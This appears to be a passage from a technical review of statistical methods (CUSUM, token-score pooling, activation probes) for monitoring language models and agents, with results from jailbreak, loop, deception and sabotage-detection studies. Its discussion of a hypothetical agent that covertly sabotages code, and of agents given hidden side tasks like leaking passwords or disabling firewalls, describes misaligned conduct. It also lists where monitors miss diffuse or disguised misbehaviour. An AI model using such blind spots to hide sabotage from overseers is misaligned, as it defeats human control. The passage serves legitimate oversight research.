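Accumulation helped more in an experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) studied harmful requests followed by a suffix that an algorithm optimized to make the model comply. Because the suffix is appended to the request, the position of its first token is known exactly.

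Their signal is next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token as it reads the prompt. For a token with entropy H, the CUSUM is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + (H − m)/s − k)

where m is the median entropy over the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions at the start of every request, and s is a robust estimate of its standard deviation. The main experiments use k = 0.

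The system prompt is always the same and comes before the user's text, so m and s are the same for every request to a given model. They set a common zero but don't remove differences between users' prompts, as a baseline from each prompt's own early tokens would.

For each of six open models, the test set had 1,012 attacks from five families of algorithms and 1,012 ordinary prompts. The researchers chose the ordinary prompts to match the more fluent attacks in perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over all its tokens. Perplexity separated the two groups no better than chance.

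The main baseline was the highest average log-loss in any window of 1 to 20 tokens, where log-loss is the negative log-probability of a token. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and raising an alarm on every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67. The CUSUM raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B and by smaller amounts on four other models, but it tied with the baseline on Vicuna-7B, at 0.77.

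The researchers also tested the signal and the pooling rule separately on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Signal | F1 from the highest single token | F1 from the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Log-loss | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Accumulation adds 12 to 14 points with either signal, and log-loss works better than the entropy used in the rest of the paper. The best log-loss window, at 15 tokens, reaches only 0.74. The suffixes continue to the end of the prompt and can keep adding evidence, unlike the hallucinations in Itkin's data, which last about 11 tokens. The signals here are also untrained, so there is more for accumulation to improve.

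At the threshold with the best F1 (0.82), 20% of the LLaMA-2-7B prompts that trigger an alarm are ordinary prompts. Together, these figures imply a false alarm on roughly one in five ordinary prompts. All the CUSUM's alarms on attacks fall inside the suffix. With the windowed methods, 13% to 38% of flagged prompts have an alarm that overlaps the boundary or alarms on both sides of it. This comparison favours slow detectors, because an alarm near the end of the suffix counts as much as one near its start.

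Setting k = 0 also departs from the usual CUSUM, whose increments are negative on average for clean data. If the clean increments average zero, the sum has no downward drift and tends to reach higher values in longer prompts. Setting k to −0.5, which adds 0.5 at every token, improved F1 on all six models, to between 0.81 and 0.86. Part of the gain could come from prompt length, since the researchers matched the ordinary prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length.

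Alshaalan and Rodrigues then set the threshold without examples from one attack family and tested on that family. With k = 0, the CUSUM's advantage disappeared. Its average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windows. These values are low partly because each test had many more ordinary prompts than attacks, but the imbalance was the same for both methods. With k = −0.5, the CUSUM kept a lead of 0.02 to 0.03.

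### When the signal can't see the failure

Entropy rises in the attacks above, but it falls when a model repeats itself with confidence. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, explain why a natural choice of signal misses such a loop. For each token that a model writes, the signal is

log-probability of the token + entropy of the model's prediction

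The average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's prediction is minus the entropy, so this signal averages zero whether or not the reasoning makes sense. In a confident loop, the next token has a probability close to 1, so its log-probability and the entropy are both close to zero, and each step adds almost nothing to the sum.

The test used synthetic streams in which the start of the loop was controlled. A monitor based on the signal raised an alarm in 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of streams with a confident loop. The proposed replacement, which combines spikes in entropy with a direct measure of repeated text, detected every loop without a false alarm. The streams were built to demonstrate this difference, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the replacement would work on real text.

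The monitor updates a running bet after each token, multiplying it by 1 + λ(a − μ). Here a is the token's score, between 0 and 1, λ is the fraction staked, and μ is the highest average score expected in healthy reasoning. The log of the bet resets to zero whenever it would turn negative, as in a CUSUM. The researchers ran the monitor on a small reasoning model's solutions to 100 school mathematics problems, with the model both at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits per weight.

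They first set μ to 0.15, below the average score of 0.23 for healthy solutions. The bet therefore tended to grow on healthy text, and the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of solutions. They then raised μ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy token scores. For the compressed model, the monitor with this setting caught 46% of failed solutions, and 61% of its alarms were correct, compared with 38% if it had flagged solutions at random.

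The false-alarm rate was still about 20%, against a nominal 5%. By Ville's inequality, a single fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold, but the monitor starts a new bet after each reset, over about a thousand tokens. The scores also depend on earlier text, so their average can exceed 0.41 in some contexts even if the overall average is lower.

These solutions are labelled only as successes or failures, so detection delays can't be measured. The signal did match the failures poorly. Exact repetition was rare, and 49% of the compressed model's wrong answers ran to the token limit without finishing. Ettifouri and colleagues also used the alarms to make the model go back and try again. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, which could be chance with only 100 problems, and it wrote 28% more tokens.

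### Finding the boundary in a finished text

Log-probability plus entropy becomes informative when someone other than the model chooses the tokens. *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find where a document switches between a human author and a language model. The basic score averages this sum over a sentence and tends to be higher for language-model text than for human writing. The main experiments use a trained variant.

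Long sentences give more reliable scores than short ones, so the researchers weight each sentence by the inverse of its score's variance, or by its length. For every possible split of a stretch of text, they compute

√(A × B/(A + B)) × |weighted mean before the split − weighted mean after it|

where A and B are the total weights on each side. This is the offline form of CUSUM. To find several boundaries, the algorithm draws many random stretches, splits the shortest one whose statistic exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process on both sides.

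They prove that the unweighted method finds the right number of boundaries with high probability if

(difference in mean score)² × length of the shortest segment ≥ c × (largest variance) × log(N/δ)

where N is the number of sentences, δ is the permitted chance of failure and c is a constant. The error in each boundary is then at most a constant times the largest variance times log(N/δ), divided by the squared difference in means. A single very short sentence can make that variance large. With weights, the guarantee depends on the total reliability of the sentences in each segment, and no method can improve on the weighted error by more than a constant factor. For the billing agent's 60 faint steps, the left side of the condition is 0.3² × 60, or 5.4, while log 400 alone is already 6.

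The researchers took 100 human-written documents from each of three collections and had language models rewrite part of each document, leaving one boundary between human and model text. They measured error with WindowDiff, the share of short windows in which the estimated and true numbers of boundaries differ.

| Method | Encyclopedia answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
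| Majority vote over neighbouring sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Change-point method, unweighted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Change-point method, weighted | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Pooling helps most where classifying single sentences produces many false boundaries. On stories, sentence-by-sentence classification finds about 12 boundaries too many, and the weighted method finds fewer than three too many. The weighted method's error of 0.28 is still high, since an older method that divides text by topic had an error of 0.31 without finding a boundary in any of the stories. On news, a majority vote does as well as change-point detection.

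The weights made almost no difference in these tests, but they helped more in a separate test with paragraphs of very different lengths. That result is relevant to agents because their steps can range from a few tokens to several thousand.

### Alarms before the failure begins

All the methods above treat an alarm before the onset as an error, if they record its timing at all. But some failures may give advance signs, and an alarm that responds to them is more useful than one that comes only once the failure has begun. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes on activations.

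One study examined responses that fall into a repetitive loop and stay in it until they reach the 4,096-token limit. Three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered 3,630 prompts ten times each. A language model marked the first token of the first loop, and people checked every test-set response that reached the limit. The researchers trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. They set each threshold so that 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm, a much stricter standard than one false alarm per 100 tokens. They did not use a CUSUM, so the alarm was raised at the first token whose score exceeded the threshold.

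| Model | AUROC for whole responses | First alarm before the onset | Same share for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages cover only looping responses that had an alarm. The probes raised an alarm in nearly all looping responses, while random alarms occurred in only about a third.

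AUROC hardly distinguishes these probes from one another, or from a rule that raises an alarm whenever a response reaches the token limit. That rule has an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model, although it can never give advance warning. This is because AUROC uses only the highest score in each response, wherever it occurs. Shuffling the scores within each response left AUROC unchanged but raised the share of first alarms that came before the onset to at least 95%. Keeping only the highest score lowered that share to 2% or less.

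Some of the early alarms may reflect response length rather than an approaching loop. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes also flag more tokens in long healthy responses than in short ones. On two kinds of prompt held out of training, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

They also trained versions of the probes that modify the layers beneath them, which requires running part of the model a second time. On all three models, these versions flagged more than twice as many of the 256 tokens before the onset as the original probes did. On Apertus, the share of first alarms that came before the onset rose only slightly, from 66% to 70%, because many of the additional flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. Reducing the false-alarm budget from 5% to 1% lowered that share to 43%.

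De Negri and colleagues also tested a simple form of pooling on Apertus with the 1% budget. They required four consecutive flagged tokens for an alarm and recalibrated the threshold to a lower value. The share of early alarms did not change for two of the three probes and fell from 24% to 20% for the third. The lower threshold did let the probes flag more of the tokens just before the onset, and for one probe the share rose from 3% to 8%.

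According to De Negri and colleagues, *Circular Reasoning* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) also applied a CUSUM to this failure, accumulating sentence by sentence the scores of a classifier trained on last-layer activations. The method detected 64% to 76% of loops before repetition began, with a lead of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. It also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of healthy responses, so these results are not comparable with those at a 5% false-alarm rate. Nor do they show how much the CUSUM contributed, which would require results from the same classifier without accumulation at the same false-alarm rate.

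### From accidental failures to deliberate ones

Even a carefully labelled onset can be far off. Reviewers moved the language model's label in 26% of the looping Apertus responses they confirmed, and in 13 of 139 cases their position was at least 256 tokens from the model's. Most of these large errors put the onset too late, which makes an alarm raised during the loop look like an advance warning. An error of that size would also obscure the 4.5-token difference that Itkin attributes to accumulation.

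The onset is harder to define when the misbehaviour is deliberate. Suppose the billing agent decides at step 180 to sabotage the code and makes its first harmful edit at step 200. If the label marks the edit, an alarm at step 185 is a miss under Itkin's scoring and an early warning under De Negri and colleagues' scoring. The alarm would be correct if it came from a probe for intent, but only luck if it came from a probe for harmful edits, because the agent had not yet made any.

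The delays measured in these experiments can't serve as estimates for sabotage, because none of the models was trying to deceive anyone. Hallucinations and loops are accidents, attackers write the suffixes, and researchers arranged the changes of author. A loop also becomes obvious in the text within a few repetitions, whereas an agent hiding its sabotage has a reason to make each step look ordinary.

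## Experiments on combining activation-probe scores across tokens

Most experiments with a labelled onset use signals from the text or from the model's predictions. Researchers have tested activation probes more widely, but usually to decide whether a whole conversation has some property. A pooling rule combines the scores of all the conversation's tokens into one verdict. Several of these rules closely resemble classical tests, and experiments comparing them show which kinds of evidence each rule detects or misses.

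### From an activation to a token score

When a model processes token j, the chosen layer produces an activation xⱼ. A linear probe computes the token's score sⱼ as a weighted sum of xⱼ's entries plus a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^−s) converts the score into a probability.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of finding a probe's weights. A difference-of-means probe uses the average activation on examples of the behaviour minus the average on examples without it. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

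Researchers also have to choose which tokens to score. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive. A probe that scored the prompt could classify the example from that instruction alone, so they score only the model's reply. For prompts about high-stakes situations, they leave out the markers that separate conversation turns, which made up 53% of the tokens and diluted the signal because they were identical in both groups.

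The labels usually apply to a whole text, so in each round of training the researchers pool the token scores, compare the result with the label and adjust the probe's weights. The pooling rule therefore affects the learned weights. The same weights can later be used with a different rule, and some monitors average the scores in training but take the maximum in use.

### Eight pooling rules

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, define the first six rules in the table. The text has n tokens, and Σ sums over all of them.

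| Rule | Pooled score | Signal it suits | Nearest classical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | Something the model has registered by the end | A test on one observation |
| Mean | Σ sⱼ / n | A shift in nearly every token | Likelihood-ratio test of fixed length |
| Maximum | largest sⱼ | One glaring token | Shewhart's control chart |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ e^(sⱼ/φ) sⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ/φ) | A few high scores at scattered positions | Likelihood ratio averaged over positions |
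| Maximum of rolling means | largest mean of T consecutive scores | An unbroken run of about T tokens | Scan statistic |
| Attention | Σ e^(q·xⱼ) (v·xⱼ) / Σ e^(q·xⱼ) | Evidence in tokens of a recognisable kind | Weighted sum over selected observations |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁ | A run of uncertain length | EWMA chart |
| Covariance | Σ xⱼᵀWxⱼ / n | A change in how activations vary together | Test for a change in covariance |

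The last token's activation summarizes a sequence better than a single observation usually does, because it carries information from earlier tokens. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which applies probes to models' forecasts, points out that the model compresses and filters this information, so pooling across tokens can recover evidence that no single position retains.

Softmax weighting lies between the mean and the maximum, and the temperature φ determines where. In the 400-step episode, the one glaring step, step 212, has a score of 6. With φ = 1, that step receives about 38% of the total weight. With φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues use, it receives 0.8%, compared with 0.25% in a plain mean. The weights also depend on the size of the scores, which training can increase. Tripling every score changes the weights in the same way as dividing φ by three.

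If exactly one token is bad and it is equally likely to be at any position, the best test averages the likelihood ratios of all the tokens. A softmax-weighted mean behaves similarly, because the highest scores dominate both.

Attention pooling uses two learned vectors, q and v. The vector q determines how much weight each token receives, and v determines the score that token contributes. The probe can therefore learn to give some kinds of token more weight even when their scores are low. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes a version with several such pairs, called heads, and an added weight for position.

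Covariance pooling responds to changes that a linear score can miss. Suppose the numbers in an activation keep the same averages during misbehaviour, but two of them start to rise and fall together. The average of any linear score stays the same, but the average product of those two numbers changes, and W contains a learned weight for every such product. In the simplest form in the table, the rule is the mean of a quadratic token score, which matches the theory because the log-likelihood ratio of two normal distributions with different covariances is quadratic.

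*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* credits covariance probes to Dooms and colleagues (2026). Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted their covariance probe from an unpublished library at the research company Goodfire. Their probe combines averages with covariances and ignores the order of the tokens in its window, so it gives the same score whether the bad tokens are consecutive or scattered.

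There is little evidence so far on whether covariance pooling beats mean pooling. *MAPS*, by ching-goodfire at Goodfire, used covariance pooling to predict whether protein mutations are harmful and obtained AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.946. However, it reports no comparison with mean pooling, and protein data is very different from agent transcripts.

### Evidence spread over a conversation

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those asking for medical or investment advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short training examples and labelled the test data, which came from six quite different collections, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations with tool-using assistants. The researchers report that people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the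 time.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Attention led on the development data, with a mean AUROC above 0.95, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Mean pooling did best with few training examples, since it has the least to learn. Using only the last token did poorly throughout. Taking the maximum, either over single tokens or over 40-token rolling means, did nearly as well as the best methods on one collection of medical dialogues, but worse elsewhere.

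McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a situation is often high-stakes because of details scattered through the conversation, and that a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring stretch discards most of them. This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the result implies for sabotage, because a high-stakes conversation has no onset and its evidence is present almost throughout.

A probe's learned attention can also put too much weight on the wrong tokens. In one example, "jammer" scores highest for high stakes, but the probe gives more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classifies the request as low-stakes. In another, the probe gives a lower score to a request for help with harassing people when it follows a request for a holiday itinerary.

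At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detects 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor detects 55%, but the monitor uses about a million times as much compute. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes are better suited to choosing cases for a second check than to being used alone.

Deception researchers were already averaging probe scores across tokens. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research did this with a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on dialogues in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which also used averaging, reached only 0.706 on the same dialogues.

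They then compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours. The table gives AUROCs for logistic-regression probes on two of their test collections.

| Pooling rule | High-stakes conversations | Sycophantic answers to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.69 | Among the top three |
| Mean | 0.77 | Below both other rules |
| Attention | 0.76 | Among the top three |

A last-token probe with difference-of-means weights had the best result on sycophancy, 0.879. A sycophantic reply agrees with a user's false claim, such as a wrong sum, and a candid reply corrects it. Both follow the same template up to the answer near the end, so averaging across tokens mixes one informative token with many uninformative ones. In one example from the training domains, attention pooling put 38% of its weight on the answer.

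These texts are much shorter than a typical agent episode. In the training data, the median number of tokens the probe scores is 58 for a high-stakes prompt and six for a deceptive reply. At these lengths, the rules differ in which tokens they emphasize, but there aren't thousands of irrelevant tokens to add noise.

### When the prompt grows to a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer prompts. They built the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained them mostly on short prompts, because training an attention probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. For the long tests, they placed a harmful request in a large body of code, at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The benign long prompts averaged more than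 900,000 tokens.

For each design, they trained probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also used these data, which contained no long prompts, to set the alarm threshold.

| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| EMA, then maximum | 11% | 2% | 14% |
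| MultiMax | 15% | 0.4% | 8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Maximum of rolling attention means | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean and the EMA use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way, and differ only in the pooling rule. Switching from the mean to the EMA cuts missed long attacks from 99% to 2% but causes many more false alarms. The EMA flags 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8% for the mean.

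As a prompt grows, a fixed threshold on the mean score becomes stricter, measured in standard deviations, while a fixed threshold on the maximum becomes easier to exceed. If tokens were independent, a threshold on the maximum that gives a false alarm on 0.3% of 1,000-token prompts would give one on 93% of 900,000-token prompts. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the increase should be smaller, but the false-alarm rate of the 20-head MultiMax still comes close to 93%.

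Long prompts can dilute an attention probe's score, even though attention can ignore irrelevant code. The attention weights always add up to 1, so even a small weight on each irrelevant token matters when there are enough of them. Suppose the attack takes up 100 tokens. To give it half the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, the probe has to weight each attack token nine times as heavily as an ordinary one. In a 900,000-token prompt, the ratio has to be about 9,000. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such extreme weights. According to the paper's text, attention raises too many alarms on long prompts, but in the paper's own results the attention probe flags no benign long prompt and misses 88% of the attacks.

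MultiMax drops the weights and sums each head's highest token score. These scores may come from different tokens, so the rule can combine a few scattered pieces of evidence. It also adds up the largest accidental score from each head, which may explain why the version with 20 heads raises so many false alarms.

The rolling attention rule produces fewer false alarms. It computes an attention-weighted average within every 10-token window and then takes the highest average. Each token is weighted relative to only the nine others in its window, however long the prompt is, and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum. In repeated resampling, this rule had a lower overall test error than the mean, EMA, attention and MultiMax baselines more than 99% of the time. It performed nearly as well as attention trained on long prompts and took fewer resources to train.

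Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The two designs they selected both resembled MultiMax. The better one performed about as well as the rolling attention rule, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

The long attacks correspond to the concentrated case in the running example because each has one harmful request in one place, so a 10-token window suits them well. The window would work poorly for sabotage that shifts each of 12,000 tokens slightly, because the rule never adds up evidence from more than 10 tokens.

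### Smoothing scores while the model writes

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitor that checks replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the company's models are still writing them. A linear probe reads the activations of all layers at every token. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16-token windows so that one stray high score can't flag a whole exchange. In use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

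The labels cover whole exchanges, although the alarm has to come partway through. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful later. An ordinary training loss, applied equally to every token, would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by

e^(smoothed score at this token/τ) / sum of the same term over all tokens

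with τ = 1. Low-scoring tokens hardly affect the loss, so the probe can treat the shared paragraph as harmless in both exchanges. In a benign exchange, the heaviest weights fall on the highest smoothed scores, which are the ones that could cause a false alarm. As τ approaches zero, training depends only on the highest score in each exchange. The loss thus targets something close to the per-episode false-alarm rate, while a loss that treats all tokens alike targets the error rate per token.

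The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the safeguards. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe let the most attacks through when it used neither smoothing nor weighting. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, letting through about 1.4% of attacks. This version did better than the smaller of two separate classifier models and almost as well as the larger, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

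In the production design, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of queries would have been refused by mistake.

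The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic. Most of the reduction comes from using the classifier on only one exchange in 18, and some from other software improvements. During 1,736 hours of attempts to break the system, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. These results are for the probe and classifier together, so they don't show how well smoothing would work alone.

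The monitors so far average over very different lengths. The next table shows how many independent scores each smoothing rule effectively averages, and how large a lasting shift of 1 is after smoothing, in standard deviations.

| Smoothing rule | Source | Independent scores | Shift after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA with α = 0.5 | Kramár and colleagues | 3 | 1.7 |
| 10-token window, equal weights | Kramár and colleagues | 10 | 3.2 |
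| 16-token window | Cunningham and colleagues | 16 | 4.0 |
| 40-token window | McKenzie and colleagues | 40 | 6.3 |

Over 80,000 tokens, smoothed scores need a threshold slightly below the 5.16 standard deviations needed for single independent scores. A run of 40 tokens shifted by 1 standard deviation would usually trigger the 40-token window but hardly ever the EMA. An EMA with α = 0.5 therefore behaves much more like a control chart on single tokens than a test that accumulates evidence.

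Even the longer windows gain little if neighbouring scores are strongly correlated. Itkin measured a correlation of 0.94 in a different kind of token score. At that correlation, 16 consecutive scores would carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and 40 would carry about as much as two.

### A probe's score as a time series

Neighbouring scores may be much less correlated for other probes. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probes' outputs through a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Without pooling, a probe's predicted probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

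The goal of the experiment was to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the final answer would be harmful. Some answers are harmful even though the reasoning looks safe, or the reverse, so a monitor that reads only the text can misjudge the answer. The experiment covered seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

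Their probe first transforms each activation with a small neural network. At each token, it takes the highest value so far of each feature in the transformed activations, and a linear layer turns these maxima into a score. Unlike a running maximum of token scores, this score can fall as the maxima rise, because some of the linear layer's weights may be negative.

Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the average AUROC was 92.5% for this maximum, 91.3% for the mean and 72.0% for the last token. The maximum beat the mean in 18 combinations. Both beat the last token in all 28, so pooling scores across tokens mattered far more than the choice between mean and maximum.

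In an earlier abstract for the ICML conference, Chrabąszcz and colleagues wrote that averaging fell to near-random performance and that only the maximum worked well. The later version covers seven models instead of four, and averaging does well on all of them, so the claim against averaging no longer holds.

The sequence of scores over the whole prompt and chain of thought is what they call a probe trajectory. They summarise it in six groups of features and train a second classifier on them:

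- Overall statistics, such as the mean, maximum and variance
- Trend, including fitted lines and the fall from an earlier peak
- Differences between the first, middle and last thirds of the reasoning
- Movement around the point where the prompt ends and the reasoning starts
- Peaks, the time spent at high scores and how often the score crosses its mean
- The position of the maximum and the ratios between the prompt's and the reasoning's scores

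To see whether these features help, the researchers tested every probe on every harmfulness collection, for a total of 112 combinations. In the 34 combinations where the original probe's AUROC was below 70%, the second classifier raised it by an average of 21.7 percentage points. There was little room for improvement where the original probe already worked well.

Some of that improvement may come from correcting a probe that ranked cases backwards. On one collection, the probe for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model had an AUROC of 30.7%, well below chance, so it tended to give harmful cases lower scores. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 69.3% without using any information about how the score moves. The second classifier reached 80.2% when trained on data from another collection and 93.3% when trained on data from the same one. The movement of the score may well have helped,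 but the original probe, recalibrated on the same data, would be a fairer baseline.

The features also made no clear difference in the cases where the reasoning and the answer disagreed. At a 5% false-positive rate, the original probe and the second classifier each detected roughly 40% of these cases. The second classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the samples were too small for this to be significant.

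The most useful features depend on the task. For harmful answers, they described where the score settled, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to its maximum. Two groups of features were enough for the best performance, and accuracy kept improving as the monitor saw more of the reasoning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also predicted errors in mathematics, where the score's volatility was more informative. Features such as the number of times the score crossed its mean worked almost as well after 5% of the reasoning as at the end.

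A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the average score could miss misbehaviour that only made the scores more erratic, so a developer has to know in advance which change to expect. The mathematics results suggest that a developer can't assume the average will rise. Transfer between two collections of mathematics problems was also uneven. A second classifier lost 18.7 points when trained on one collection and tested on the other, but only 3.3 points in the opposite direction.

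### How close these rules come to sequential tests

Rolling means, EMAs and running maxima can all raise an alarm during an episode, so they are sequential in the everyday sense. But a sequential test also specifies how much evidence each score adds and how often the running total will cross the threshold by chance.

Token scores do not directly give the log-likelihood ratios that a CUSUM adds up. Suppose a developer trains a mean-pooled logistic probe on texts of 50 tokens. The probe's average score estimates the log-odds for the whole text. If the tokens are independent, those log-odds are the sum of 50 log-likelihood ratios plus a constant, so each token's score is about 50 times its log-likelihood ratio. A CUSUM still works when every score is multiplied by the same factor, but if the training texts vary in length, no single factor applies, and the developer would have to recalibrate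 the scores on labelled tokens.

The mean also does not grow with the amount of evidence. A text of 10,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens receive the same verdict if both have an average score of 0.3, although the longer text provides 100 times the evidence if tokens are independent. This is harmless when all texts have similar lengths. But an agent episode grows from zero to perhaps 80,000 tokens, so the same threshold is too lax at the start and too strict at the end.

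Anthropic's monitor comes closest of those here to controlling false alarms over a whole run, because its training penalises the highest smoothed score in each benign exchange. Its threshold still depends on the lengths and types of conversation used to set it. The Gemini results show how much a monitor's performance can change when its threshold is applied to prompts hundreds of times longer.

These experiments account for correlation between token scores mainly by trial and error. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, tuned their probes' settings, including the window length, over a grid of values. A window may work well on validation data because it matches the length of the signal, the correlation of the noise, or both, and these could differ in another deployment. Chrabąszcz and colleagues measure a trajectory's autocorrelation at short lags, but they use it to help predict the answer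 rather than to adjust how much the scores count as evidence.

Detection delay is the least developed part of these experiments. McKenzie and colleagues give each conversation one score. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the alarm sounds at any point in the reply, so an alarm on the last sentence of harmful instructions counts as much as one on the first. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the share of attacks that succeed. Chrabąszcz and colleagues come closer to measuring timing by plotting curves against the share of reasoning seen so far, but these curves show how early an outcome becomes predictable and have no onset from which to count a delay.

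None of these comparisons includes a CUSUM. The most similar method is a trajectory feature that Chrabąszcz and colleagues borrow from finance, which measures how far a score has fallen from its highest point so far. Unlike that feature, a CUSUM can respond to a score that stays slightly high for a long time without reaching a notable peak. A CUSUM requires a guess about the size of the shift, while a rolling mean requires a guess about its duration. Finding out which is easier to guess for sabotage would require comparing the two methods on the same token scores, at the same rate of false alarms per episode, and on episodes long enough for the difference to show.

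## Experiments and field reports on whole agent episodes

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not covered, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories. It reasoned that controls on single actions can't capture the intent of a run that unfolds over days or weeks. The post's summary includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

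Researchers have measured such rates in test environments. Some read the model's activations, while others use external signals that an outsider could record, such as the agent's text, its tool calls and how long each call took. Results with external signals show how well a statistical method works on real episodes, but they are weak evidence about what activations contain.

### A question after every tool call

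The main experiment with internal signals is FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), for which Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 training transcripts, half of which end in a falsehood. They made about three quarters of the transcripts by taking material from an existing dataset and adding a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a true or false reply. Most of the others come from models that played deception games or answered under pressure to lie.

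The falsehoods contradict either an earlier part of the transcript or a well-known fact, so the same labels work for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. For the three largest models they tested, performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving with more training data at the full set of about 153,000 transcripts.

Those three models, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, were also the agents in the main tests. On SHADE-Arena, each agent ran 14 scenarios 25 times honestly and 25 times with a hidden side task, for 700 episodes. On BashArena, each agent ran 628 tasks once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall, for 3,140 episodes. The Qwen agent's episodes averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 66 on BashArena.

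Each step's score comes from the yes-or-no question that the researchers inserted after the step's tool call. All four probe designs read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The linear probe and the small neural network read only one token at the end of the inserted answer. The covariance probe and the axial probe read every token of the inserted question and answer. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends alternately across tokens and across layers.

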